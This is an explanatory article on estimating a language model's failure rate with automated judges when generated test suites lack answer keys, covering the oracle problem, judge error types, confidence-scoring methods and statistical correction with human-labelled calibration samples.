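# Judging model answers without an answer key in generated test suites

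## Generated tests, missing answer keys and automated judges

Automated judging without an answer key evaluates a language model by having another model assess whether each of its answers is right. It is used with generated test suites, which are sets of test questions written by a program or a language model instead of people. These suites are cheap and can be very large, but many lack gold labels, which are trusted records of whether a given answer is right. Researchers call the assessing model a judge and its output for each answer a verdict, such as "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". Evaluators usually use the verdicts to estimate the tested model's failure rate, the share of its answers that are actually wrong on a stated set of questions. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that estimate, because the judge also makes mistakes and nobody sees them without gold labels.

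### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues describe a software test as an input and an oracle, which determines whether the program passed. Inputs are easy to produce in bulk, but it is hard to know the right output for each one, and engineers call this the oracle problem. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They also observe that nearly four decades of research on generating inputs had brought many advances, none of which addressed how to check the outputs.

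*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Choosing 1900 as an input is easy, but to grade an output of "false", the tester must already know that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400. That rule is public, but for most real programs nobody has the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

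The obvious remedy is to have the model that writes the question write the answer key as well, but results so far are mostly discouraging. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write complete tests for seven programming benchmarks and traced each faulty test to its cause. On every benchmark, roughly 80% or more of the faults were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two open models, each with under ten billion parameters, write tests for competitive-programming problems. They scored only inputs on which all the available accepted programs ran and gave the same output, which ought to favour the models. On the external problem set, the expected outputs matched those of the accepted programs 28% of the time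 for one model and 50% for the other. Because both models are small, these figures are a poor guide to how the strongest current systems would perform.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well the same models judged solutions and wrote the tests that define a correct solution. On programming tasks the models judged solutions fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, because the models invented requirements that were not in the task. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected outputs with those of a reference program, the repaired suites rejected about 94% of wrong solutions, so the models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the outputs. The main experiments allowed no step-by-step reasoning. Allowing it closed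 the gap between judging and test writing where the task followed a compact rule, but for test suites it helped one newer model and not another.

This asymmetry is probably the best argument for using a judge, since a model that cannot write a reliable key may still recognise a wrong answer. Molinelli and colleagues report a more favourable result for model-written oracles. Assertions that models wrote for Java projects caught 43% of deliberately planted bugs, compared with 45% for programmers' assertions. But the researchers discarded any generated assertion that the existing code failed, so they measured how well the assertions protect code that already works, which is easier than finding out whether the code works.

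Paying people to label every item would supply the missing answers, but it would defeat the purpose of generating tests automatically. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, uses no human annotation during construction so that the benchmark can grow without a matching labelling budget. A later human audit found a low rate of bad labels overall, but they clustered among the hardest items, which also best separate strong judges from weaker ones.

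Some suites include "gold" labels that no person has checked. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer, and a second pass then picked an answer without seeing the intended one. Only rows where the two answers matched were kept. This screening cannot remove an error that both passes share, and the paper states plainly that every label is a model's opinion.

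### One test from end to end

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested in-car assistants that recommend places to go. A search program picks a set of features, for example a bar, Italian, rated 4, with a polite tone. A language model turns these into a request that a driver might make. The assistant replies with a sentence and a structured record of the venue it found. A judge then receives the request and the reply and scores how well they fit together. A cut-off converts the score into a pass or a failure. In the navigation tests, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the requests and judged the replies. The study ran more than 234,000 tests across three systems, too many for anyone to read each reply.

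No one wrote down the correct reply. If the assistant recommends a Chinese restaurant or invents a venue, the test records a failure only if the automatic scoring detects the error.

In the last step, the evaluator divides the number of "incorrect" verdicts by the number of tests. *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines its error rate this way, as the proportion of all generated questions that the target model answers incorrectly. According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, evaluators commonly report the fraction of answers that the judge marks correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that such an average estimates how often the judge marks answers correct, and that this rate is guaranteed to equal the model's true accuracy only if the judge is perfect.

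The failure rate also depends on the questions asked. The search in *STELLAR* generates new requests from those that came closest to exposing a failure, so its failure rate applies to the requests that search produced. A driver making everyday requests would see a different rate.

A fault early in the chain can affect every later step unnoticed. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes how he had models write a true and a false answer to each question in Turkish, then asked judges to pick the true one. One judge chose correctly on about 64% of the items from one generator, compared with 96% on a comparable English benchmark. The 32-point gap held when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, and a controlled swap of generators seemed to confirm it. The cause was a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter replies, which had also applied to the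 generator and cut its false answers down to a few words. The gap vanished once Ballı fixed the limit. He found the fault by reading the raw items. The statistical checks had all missed it because they used only the judges' verdicts.

### What a judge takes in and gives out

A judge is a function J(q, a) that takes a question q and an answer a and returns a score. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the simplest version, scoring 1 if the judge marks the answer correct and 0 if not, and lets the judge abstain when uncertain. Both ideas have counterparts in older theory. Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function to true or false, which may return nothing for some cases, and a probabilistic oracle as one that returns a number between 0 and 1.

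A reference-free judge receives only the question and the answer. A reference-based judge also receives a reference answer, which is a known good answer to the question (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026). The reference makes the judge's task easier but introduces an ambiguity. Valjakka and Mylläri (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two criteria that evaluators tend to conflate: whether the reference fully supports the answer, and whether the answer is free of false claims. An answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the first criterion but passes the second. When Valjakka and Mylläri compared automatic labelling methods, the methods disagreed substantially with one another and with human annotators.

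Without a reference answer, a judge model relies on what it learned in training, unless the question supplies the facts. Mughal and Bilal propose asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. Just over half of the 83 software-testing studies they reviewed reach verdicts without a specification. An oracle of this kind can work where no description of correct behaviour exists, but if someone challenges its verdict, there is little to cite in its defence.

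Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, note that the judge may be the same model that produced the answer or a different one. The worry with self-judging, where a model grades its own answers, is that a model that got a question wrong because it lacked some knowledge will still lack that knowledge when it grades.

A judge can score one answer at a time or compare two and pick the better one. Comparisons yield a win rate, but the better of two answers may still be wrong. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that comparisons produce balanced labels by design, so plain accuracy is a reasonable measure of the judge. That balance isn't guaranteed when answers are scored one at a time, because most of them may be right or most of them wrong. A failure rate requires verdicts on single answers, so the rest of the discussion concerns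 those.

### Truth against verdict

Setting the truth about an answer against a two-way verdict gives four outcomes.

| | Judge calls it correct | Judge calls it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Right answer accepted | False alarm |
| **Answer is wrong** | False pass | Wrong answer caught |

A false pass is a wrong answer that the judge calls correct. A false alarm is a right answer that the judge calls incorrect. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge calls correct, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge calls incorrect. Papers that count failures as the "positive" class swap the two names, as Collot and colleagues do in their safety example. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it has no false passes and complete if it has no false alarms, and an oracle cannot in general be both. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*,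 Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) found that some model-written software tests also raised false alarms by rejecting the corrected version of a program.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the truth, doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. If 80 of 100 answers are right, the true failure rate is 20%. A strict judge that catches every wrong answer but rejects 10 right ones is 90% accurate, and so is a lenient judge that accepts every right answer but passes 10 wrong ones.

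| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10 | 0 |
| False passes | 0 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Reported failure rate | 30% | 10% |

Both judges are 90% accurate, yet one reports three times the failure rate of the other. The reported number of failures is the true number, plus the false alarms, minus the false passes. A third judge with 5 errors of each kind would also be 90% accurate and would report exactly 20%, but only because its errors cancel. If that judge graded a better model, with 95 right answers and 5 wrong, at the same sensitivity and specificity, it would report a failure rate of nearly 10%, about twice the true rate. Lee and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that calls every answer correct and so reports 100% accuracy for any model.

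Real judges show the same distortion. Collot and colleagues, at Meta, compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. By their counts, the first judge flagged 196 responses and the second flagged 116, giving rates of 19.6% and 11.6% when the true rate was 8.3%. The second judge is more accurate overall (90% against 85%), and its rate is closer to the true one. Collot and colleagues nonetheless prefer the first for comparing models, because it shrinks a real difference between two models to 61% of its size, while the second shrinks it to 49%. The second would have been the better choice here for someone who wanted the rate itself and couldn't correct it.

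### Score formats and three views of their use

Many judges return something finer than pass or fail. *UQLM*, a software package that Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues described in *UQLM* (2026), offers four formats:

- Two-way: incorrect or correct, scored 0 or 1.
- Three-way: incorrect, uncertain or correct, scored 0, 0.5 or 1, a prompt that Bouchard and Chauhan credit to Chen and Mueller.
- Five-point: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
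- Continuous: any number from 0 to 1.

For every format except the two-way one, the evaluator also needs a rule for which scores count as failures. Bouchard and Chauhan treat every answer that scores below a threshold as wrong.

Researchers hold three views on what to do with such scores. One is to use them as they are. *UQLM* serves people who do this when they have no ground truth for a new answer and want a signal about whether to doubt it.

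Another approach is to use labelled answers to correct for the judge's errors. People label a modest calibration sample that the judge has also scored, then use the judge's error rates on that sample to adjust the total. Lee and colleagues take this approach, as does *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which combines a small set of expensive labels with a much larger pool of cheap verdicts to estimate a failure rate.

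The remaining view is that generated suites should contain only tests whose answers a program can check. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026), a paper on testing hardware designs, explains why. When models produce both the design and the oracle, a mismatch may be due to an error in either, but if the oracle is a trusted reference, the error is in the design.

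## The case for using a judge's verdicts as they are

An evaluator who uses a judge's verdicts as they are assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one, that judging is cheap enough to cover every test, and that a judge allowed to reply "uncertain" will do so when it cannot assess an answer. If these assumptions hold, the remaining verdicts are mostly right, and paying people to label a sample adds little beyond the cost.

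### Is checking easier than answering?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Wei also lists tasks where checking is as hard as solving, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He notes that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, but a generated suite often has no key. The argument therefore works best where a wrong answer conflicts with something the judge can see in the question.

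A judge may be able to check factual answers even though there is no working to inspect. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can recognise facts they cannot recall. The researchers invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to check answers faded more slowly.

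The gap also appears in a large commercial model. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. When Davidson and colleagues showed it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, which would be its sensitivity and specificity as a judge on this subject. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view.

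Those rates still don't give an accurate failure rate. Suppose they held for a tested model that got 90 of 100 scores right. The judge would mark 18 right scores as wrong and about one wrong score as right, so it would report a failure rate of roughly 27% instead of 10%. In addition, the wrong scores in the experiment were altered versions of the right ones, and models' real mistakes may be harder to spot.

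The advantage depends on how well the training data covers a fact. The models never became reliable at both answering and checking for winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, but they could mostly do both for S&P 500 closing prices, which many sources record. A judge benefits most from the gap between answering and checking on facts between these extremes. Facts that change cause a different problem. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one too. A judge that did the same would pass out-of-date answers.

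Cheaper judges also tend to be less accurate, and they may be more lenient. In Google's Gemini 3 family, using a smaller model reduced the ability to reject wrong statements more than the ability to accept right ones. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap between checking and answering in Google's or OpenAI's models, and it made OpenAI's more willing to accept both right and wrong statements. The smallest GPT 5.4 model sensibly declined to answer most questions on thinly covered topics, since it nearly always got them wrong. It was less cautious when asked to check an answer, which suggests that a judge may not say "uncertain" when it should.

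### Where the three-way signal comes from

Scoring correct, uncertain and incorrect as 1, 0.5 and 0 goes back to Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*. They wanted a confidence score for answers from commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. This three-way score is one of two measurements that their method, BSDetector, combines.

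For this part, the model checks its own answer. It first sees the original question and the proposed answer, and chooses whether the answer is correct, incorrect, or "I am not sure". It then answers a second question, "Are you really sure the proposed answer is correct?", with the same three choices. Both times, it must write an explanation before it chooses. The self-check score S is the average over the rounds.

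With two rounds, S can take five values, and the middle one, 0.5, is ambiguous. A model gets it by giving two unsure verdicts or by replying "correct" and then "incorrect".

Chen and Mueller chose three options because, when they asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the ratings were nearly always above 90, even for answers that didn't warrant it. With the coarser scale, the model must at least either give a definite verdict or mark the answer as uncertain.

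The other measurement is answer consistency, based on the idea that a model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to give different answers when a question is repeated. BSDetector submits the question five more times, with more random output and an instruction to reason step by step. A small language model trained to detect contradictions then compares each new answer with the original. If p is the probability it assigns to a contradiction, averaged over both orders of the pair, the similarity is s = 1 − p. Because the small model is unreliable on one-word answers, Chen and Mueller add an exact-match term r, which is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if not. Each new answer scores 0.8s + 0.2r, and the consistency score O is the average of the five.

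The overall confidence is a weighted average of the two parts:

C = βO + (1 − β)S, with β = 0.7

Suppose a model's answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney. In five more tries, its answer is Sydney twice and Canberra three times. Assume the small model gives a contradiction probability of 0 for a repeat of Sydney and 0.95 for Canberra. Each Sydney answer scores 1 and each Canberra answer scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so O is (2 + 0.12) / 5, or about 0.42. If the model's answers to the two follow-up questions are "correct" and "I am not sure", S is 0.75. The overall confidence is 0.7 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.52. The table compares this case with two in which the model repeats the error every time.

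| New answers that repeat "Sydney" | Self-check replies | O | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | Correct, not sure | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 5 of 5 | Correct, not sure | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 of 5 | Incorrect, incorrect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

In the last row the model has rejected its own answer twice, yet the answer still gets a higher score than the one in the first row. Chen and Mueller included the self-check partly to catch errors that a model repeats every time, but at these weights it can lower the score by 0.3 at most. (They also write that β should be larger the more one trusts the self-check. In the formula as printed, a larger β gives the self-check less weight.)

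### The 2023 results

Chen and Mueller tested the method on two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, using two sets of school maths problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), common-sense questions (CSQA) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). They measured it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 if the scores are random.

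| Questions | Model | Three-way self-check alone | Repeated sampling alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.521 | 0.614 | 0.867 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.831 | 0.660 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.936 |
| SVAMP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.839 | 0.671 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.743 |
| CSQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.506 | 0.583 | 0.769 |
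| TriviaQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.653 | 0.769 | 0.828 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.817 |

The self-check alone ranged from 0.506, almost chance, to 0.839. The combined score ranged from 0.743 to 0.951 and was the highest in every row. The repeated-sampling column uses a simpler consistency score, without the step-by-step instruction or the exact-match term, so the combined score's lead doesn't come from the self-check alone. Removing only the step-by-step instruction lowered the combined score for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K from 0.951 to 0.837.

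The self-check improved sharply between the two models on the maths problems, from 0.521 to 0.831 on GSM8K, but barely improved on the trivia questions. That fits Wei's distinction, since a model can check a maths answer by working through the problem again, which it can't do with a trivia answer.

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, not whether it gives the right failure rate. A judge that marks every right answer "uncertain" and every wrong one "incorrect" has an AUROC of 1, but an evaluator who counts only "correct" as a pass would report that the model failed every test.

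Chen and Mueller also had GPT-4 mark Text-Davinci-003's answers to TriviaQA as correct or incorrect without showing it the reference answers. GPT-4 was right 83.67% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Text-Davinci-003 got about 70% of these questions right, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right about that often. They concluded that GPT-4's grading was less reliable than one would hope.

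To improve on it, they applied BSDetector to the judge, so the confidence score described GPT-4's verdict instead of the original answer. They proposed two uses for low confidence. One is to send the least confident verdicts to people. With the same number of human labels, this made grading more accurate than sending randomly chosen verdicts, both on TriviaQA and on a set of summaries that people had rated for quality.

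The other use, which needs no people, is to drop the 20% of verdicts with the lowest confidence and average the rest. Chen and Mueller repeated this on 500 random samples of 500 answers each, and the average came closer to the human result than when they kept everything or dropped a random 20%. On TriviaQA, they report that the accuracy consistently reached 1.0. If that means every remaining verdict was right, then nearly all of GPT-4's errors, about 16 in every 100 verdicts, were in the 20% they dropped. Dropping low-confidence verdicts also changes which questions the average covers, and this can bias a failure rate when the dropped answers are wrong more often than the rest.

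### From a research method to a default setting

With the UQLM toolkit, an engineer can run the self-check in a few lines of code. Bouchard and Chauhan define the judge as a function J that returns one of the same three values, 0, 0.5 and 1. When a model judges its own answer, it receives the question and answer without the conversation that produced them.

The documentation for CVS Health's toolkit, written by staff at the American healthcare company, lists this three-way format, *Ternary Judge (True/False/Uncertain)*, as the default and recommends it for most uses. Many people who use the signal have therefore probably never deliberately chosen between it and the alternatives.

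The UQLM prompt differs from Chen and Mueller's original in ways that could matter. It shows the judge the question and the proposed answer, and tells it to reply with only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". It repeats that instruction in capital letters and forbids the judge from answering the question again. Chen and Mueller asked for an explanation before each choice, then asked a second time. The UQLM judge is asked only once, and it can't work through the problem first unless the model reasons before it replies.

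Using the judge's verdicts as they are takes one short model call per answer, or 10,000 calls to grade 10,000 answers. The full BSDetector method needs five new answers and two follow-up questions for each original answer, or 70,000 calls in total.

The toolkit also supports panels of judges, and CVS Health's *Panel of LLM Judges* can combine their scores by average, median, minimum or maximum. If three judges return "correct", "correct" and "incorrect", the average is 0.67, the median and maximum are 1, and the minimum is 0. An evaluator who wants to pass few wrong answers would take the minimum, but this rejects more correct ones. Averaging again hides whether the judges disagreed or were unsure, because one "correct" and one "incorrect" average to 0.5, the same as two "uncertain" verdicts. Panels can mix score formats too, and in CVS Health's five-point format 0.5 means "partially correct",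 which describes the answer rather than the judge's doubt.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the scores on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They kept only the answers that scored above a cut-off and measured how many of those were right. If a score helps predict whether an answer is right, raising the cut-off should raise the accuracy of the answers that remain.

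Filtering answers by consistency score raised accuracy substantially. On NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, 28% of Gemini's answers were right overall, but 63% of those with a consistency score above 0.6 were right. Filtering by scores based on the probabilities that the model gave to its own words raised accuracy on SVAMP from 70% to 85%. Filtering by the judge's score brought what Bouchard and Chauhan call "negligible" improvements on four of the six benchmarks, including NQ-Open and SVAMP. On SVAMP, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for the best consistency score. On NQ-Open, 34% of the answers that the best judge accepted were right, barely above the 28% for all answers.

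This result weakens the case for using verdicts uncorrected, at least from judges of that generation. It is also hard to reconcile with Chen and Mueller's SVAMP result, where the three-way self-check reached 0.839 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bouchard and Chauhan plot Gemini's results in the main paper and report that GPT-3.5's were similar, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The one-word reply is a plausible cause, since a model that can't write out its working has little chance of checking a maths problem. Bouchard and Chauhan say that newer models or other prompts might do better.

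### What newer models change

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reran the toolkit with newer models. Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the same three models plus Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as judges. The judges used the five-point format, so the results don't test the three-way signal itself. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each kind on TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects.

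| Answers from | Questions | Consistency | Word probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | TriviaQA | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| Llama-3-8B | PopQA | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4o | PopQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PopQA | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.728 |

Judges now often perform about as well as other methods. For Llama-3-8B, the weakest model tested, a judge gave the best score on three of the four benchmarks. For the two stronger models, judges were usually close to the other methods and sometimes behind.

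On TriviaQA, though, every method did much worse on the stronger models' answers. Chauhan's explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer errors when it is uncertain, so a larger share of its remaining errors are answers it gives confidently every time. Consistency scores can't detect these errors because the answers all agree, and word probabilities can't because the model gives the wrong answer a high probability. Only a judge trained on different data has a chance of catching them. This is a reason to prefer judges over the alternatives, but it also means that judging gets harder as the tested model improves.

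No method worked on the fourth benchmark, which consists of questions that have no known answer. The best AUROC for any model was 0.587. The tested models made up answers and repeated them confidently, and the judges could not reliably detect this. A program that generates thousands of test questions may well produce some that nobody can answer, and a judge's verdict on these is little better than chance.

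For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and built judges to screen models' attempts at them. They first tested the judges on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions with known answers. As models improved, their accuracy as judges rose faster than their accuracy at answering. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy.

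Supporters of uncorrected verdicts can point to that trend, but nearly all the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have done better than 65%. In Nie and colleagues' detailed results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked only to judge correctness, accepted 445 of 500 answers when just 65 were right. An evaluator who took those verdicts at face value would have reported a failure rate of 11% when the true rate was 87%.

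More elaborate judging helped a great deal. The most precise judge checked each answer in three stages. It first worked out what question the answer would fit and compared that with the real one, then checked the facts and logic, and finally checked correctness. Each stage ran three times, two different models did the judging, and an answer had to pass every time. This judge accepted 40 answers, which implied a failure rate of 92%, close to the true rate. But the estimate was close because the judge's errors partly cancelled, since 24 of the 40 answers it accepted were wrong and it rejected 49 of the 65 right answers.

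A poor judge may not even put the tested models in the right order. Nie and colleagues had six judges of varying strength rank five models, and only the strongest judge matched the true order. Four of the five models came first under at least one judge. The researchers therefore don't use verdicts alone to rank models on the unsolved questions, and pass the accepted answers to human experts. At the time of publication, experts had checked 91 of the 144 accepted answers and found 10 of them correct.

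These questions are some of the hardest available, and stronger models have since replaced every judge in the study. A current model grading requests for restaurant recommendations would surely do better. But an evaluator without labelled answers can't tell how much better, or whether a particular suite is closer in difficulty to restaurant requests or to Humanity's Last Exam.

### Disagreement between models

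A second model can also provide a signal without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed one model's answer to another model and measure how surprised the second model is by it. If the first model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second, having read the question, will give "1942" a low probability. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, averages this surprise over the T tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer:

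CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(token) )

Here p is the probability that the second model assigns to each token, given the question and the preceding part of the answer. The second model generates no text, so the measure takes less compute than a one-word verdict that follows any reasoning. It can also reveal errors the first model made confidently, which that model's own uncertainty can't show.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Pairing models of the same size from different families worked as well on that exam as having a large model check a small one. On open-ended trivia questions, the second model needed to know more than the first. For one pair of nearly equal models, the AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than chance, apparently because both lacked the same knowledge.

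Gorbett and Jana also asked the second model directly whether the answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes". This barely beat chance, with average AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers did far better, at 0.76 to 0.90, although it takes more compute because the second model has to write an answer. The case for judges assumes the opposite result, but these models all had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the direct question again left no room for reasoning.

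According to Gorbett and Jana, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) showed that differences in meaning between the answers of similar-sized models capture uncertainty that one model's consistency misses. To find out which answers were right, Hamidieh and colleagues gave a judge the gold answers and told it to ignore its own knowledge.

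Perplexity has no natural cut-off between right and wrong answers, and a correct answer can score badly because of unusual wording. To count failures with it, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off, and choosing a good one takes some labelled answers.

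## The case for correcting verdicts with human-labelled answers

Besides setting a cut-off, an evaluator can use labelled answers to correct the judge's count, as epidemiologists have long done with screening tests. A test that misses some infected people and flags some healthy ones gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is, but anyone who knows the test's error rates can calculate the right one. Supporters of correction see a judge as the same kind of instrument. It doesn't have to be highly accurate, as long as it beats guessing and its error rates are the same on the answers people labelled as on the answers it grades alone. They consider the measurement incomplete until the evaluator has corrected the raw count.

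Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues applied it to judges in an ICML 2026 paper.

### From the raw count to the true rate

Let θ be the tested model's true accuracy, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge can call an answer correct in two ways. Either the answer is right and the judge accepts it, which happens with probability θq1, or the answer is wrong and the judge passes it anyway, which happens with probability (1 − θ)(1 − q0). If p is the share of answers that the judge calls correct, its expected value is the sum of the two:

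E[p] = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, for which E[p] = 0.6θ + 0.3.

| True accuracy | Accuracy the judge reports | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 0% | 30% | +30 points |

When most answers are right, there are few wrong ones to pass, so false alarms outnumber false passes and the judge makes the model look worse than it is. The model looks better than it is when many answers are wrong, because false passes then outnumber false alarms. The two errors cancel at θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, for this judge. Like Meta's two safety judges, this judge also shrinks real differences between models. A 40-point difference (90% against 50%) becomes 24 points, because the judge multiplies it by q0 + q1 − 1, which is 0.6 here.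 This factor, known as Youden's index or J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ̂ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

A reported accuracy of 84% becomes (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 90%. For a reported failure rate r, the corrected rate is (r − (1 − q1))/J. In the earlier comparison, the strict judge reported a failure rate of 30% and the lenient judge reported 10% for the same answers. Correcting each rate with that judge's own error rates gives the true rate of 20% in both cases.

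Researchers already use this correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism. On a calibration set, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% similar pairs to about 2%, but hardly changes a raw figure of 20%. Even a good judge can therefore be off by a factor of two when it counts something rare.

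### How many labels it takes

Nobody knows q0 and q1 exactly. Suppose the evaluator estimates them from a calibration sample with m1 right answers and m0 wrong ones, and the judge has graded n other answers alone. The variance of the corrected accuracy is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

More tests shrink only the p(1 − p)/n term, while the other two terms shrink only with more labels. Dividing by J² increases the whole variance when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues build a 95% confidence interval from this variance, with slight adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

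Suppose the judge in the example calls 84% of 10,000 answers correct, and its error rates are estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from 82% to 100%, so the failure rate could be 0% to 18%. An interval around the raw score that ignores the judge's errors would be 84% plus or minus 0.7 points, which is much narrower but excludes the true value of 90%. In simulations with 1,000 tests and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy at which the judge's errors cancel out.

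Lee and colleagues say that about 200 calibration labels are needed for an interval narrower than 0.1 when this judge reports an accuracy of 30% on a very large test set. That example is unusually favourable because a score of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, so the formula cuts off the half or so of the interval that lies below zero. Even then, 200 labels, 100 of each kind, give a width of about 0.13 by the published formula, and getting below 0.1 takes nearly 200 of each kind.

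The evaluator can save some labels by dividing them unequally between right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the best division is roughly

m0 = (1/p − 1) √κ · m1, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1)

They propose labelling about ten answers of each kind first, using those to estimate κ, and then choosing the rest. With p = 0.84 and κ = 3, the rule calls for labelling 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, which narrows the margin of error from about 9.0 points to 7.6. But nobody knows which answers are wrong before labelling them, so if 10% are wrong, finding 50 takes about 500 labels. The rule is therefore most useful to someone who already has a pool of labelled answers, perhaps from another test suite.

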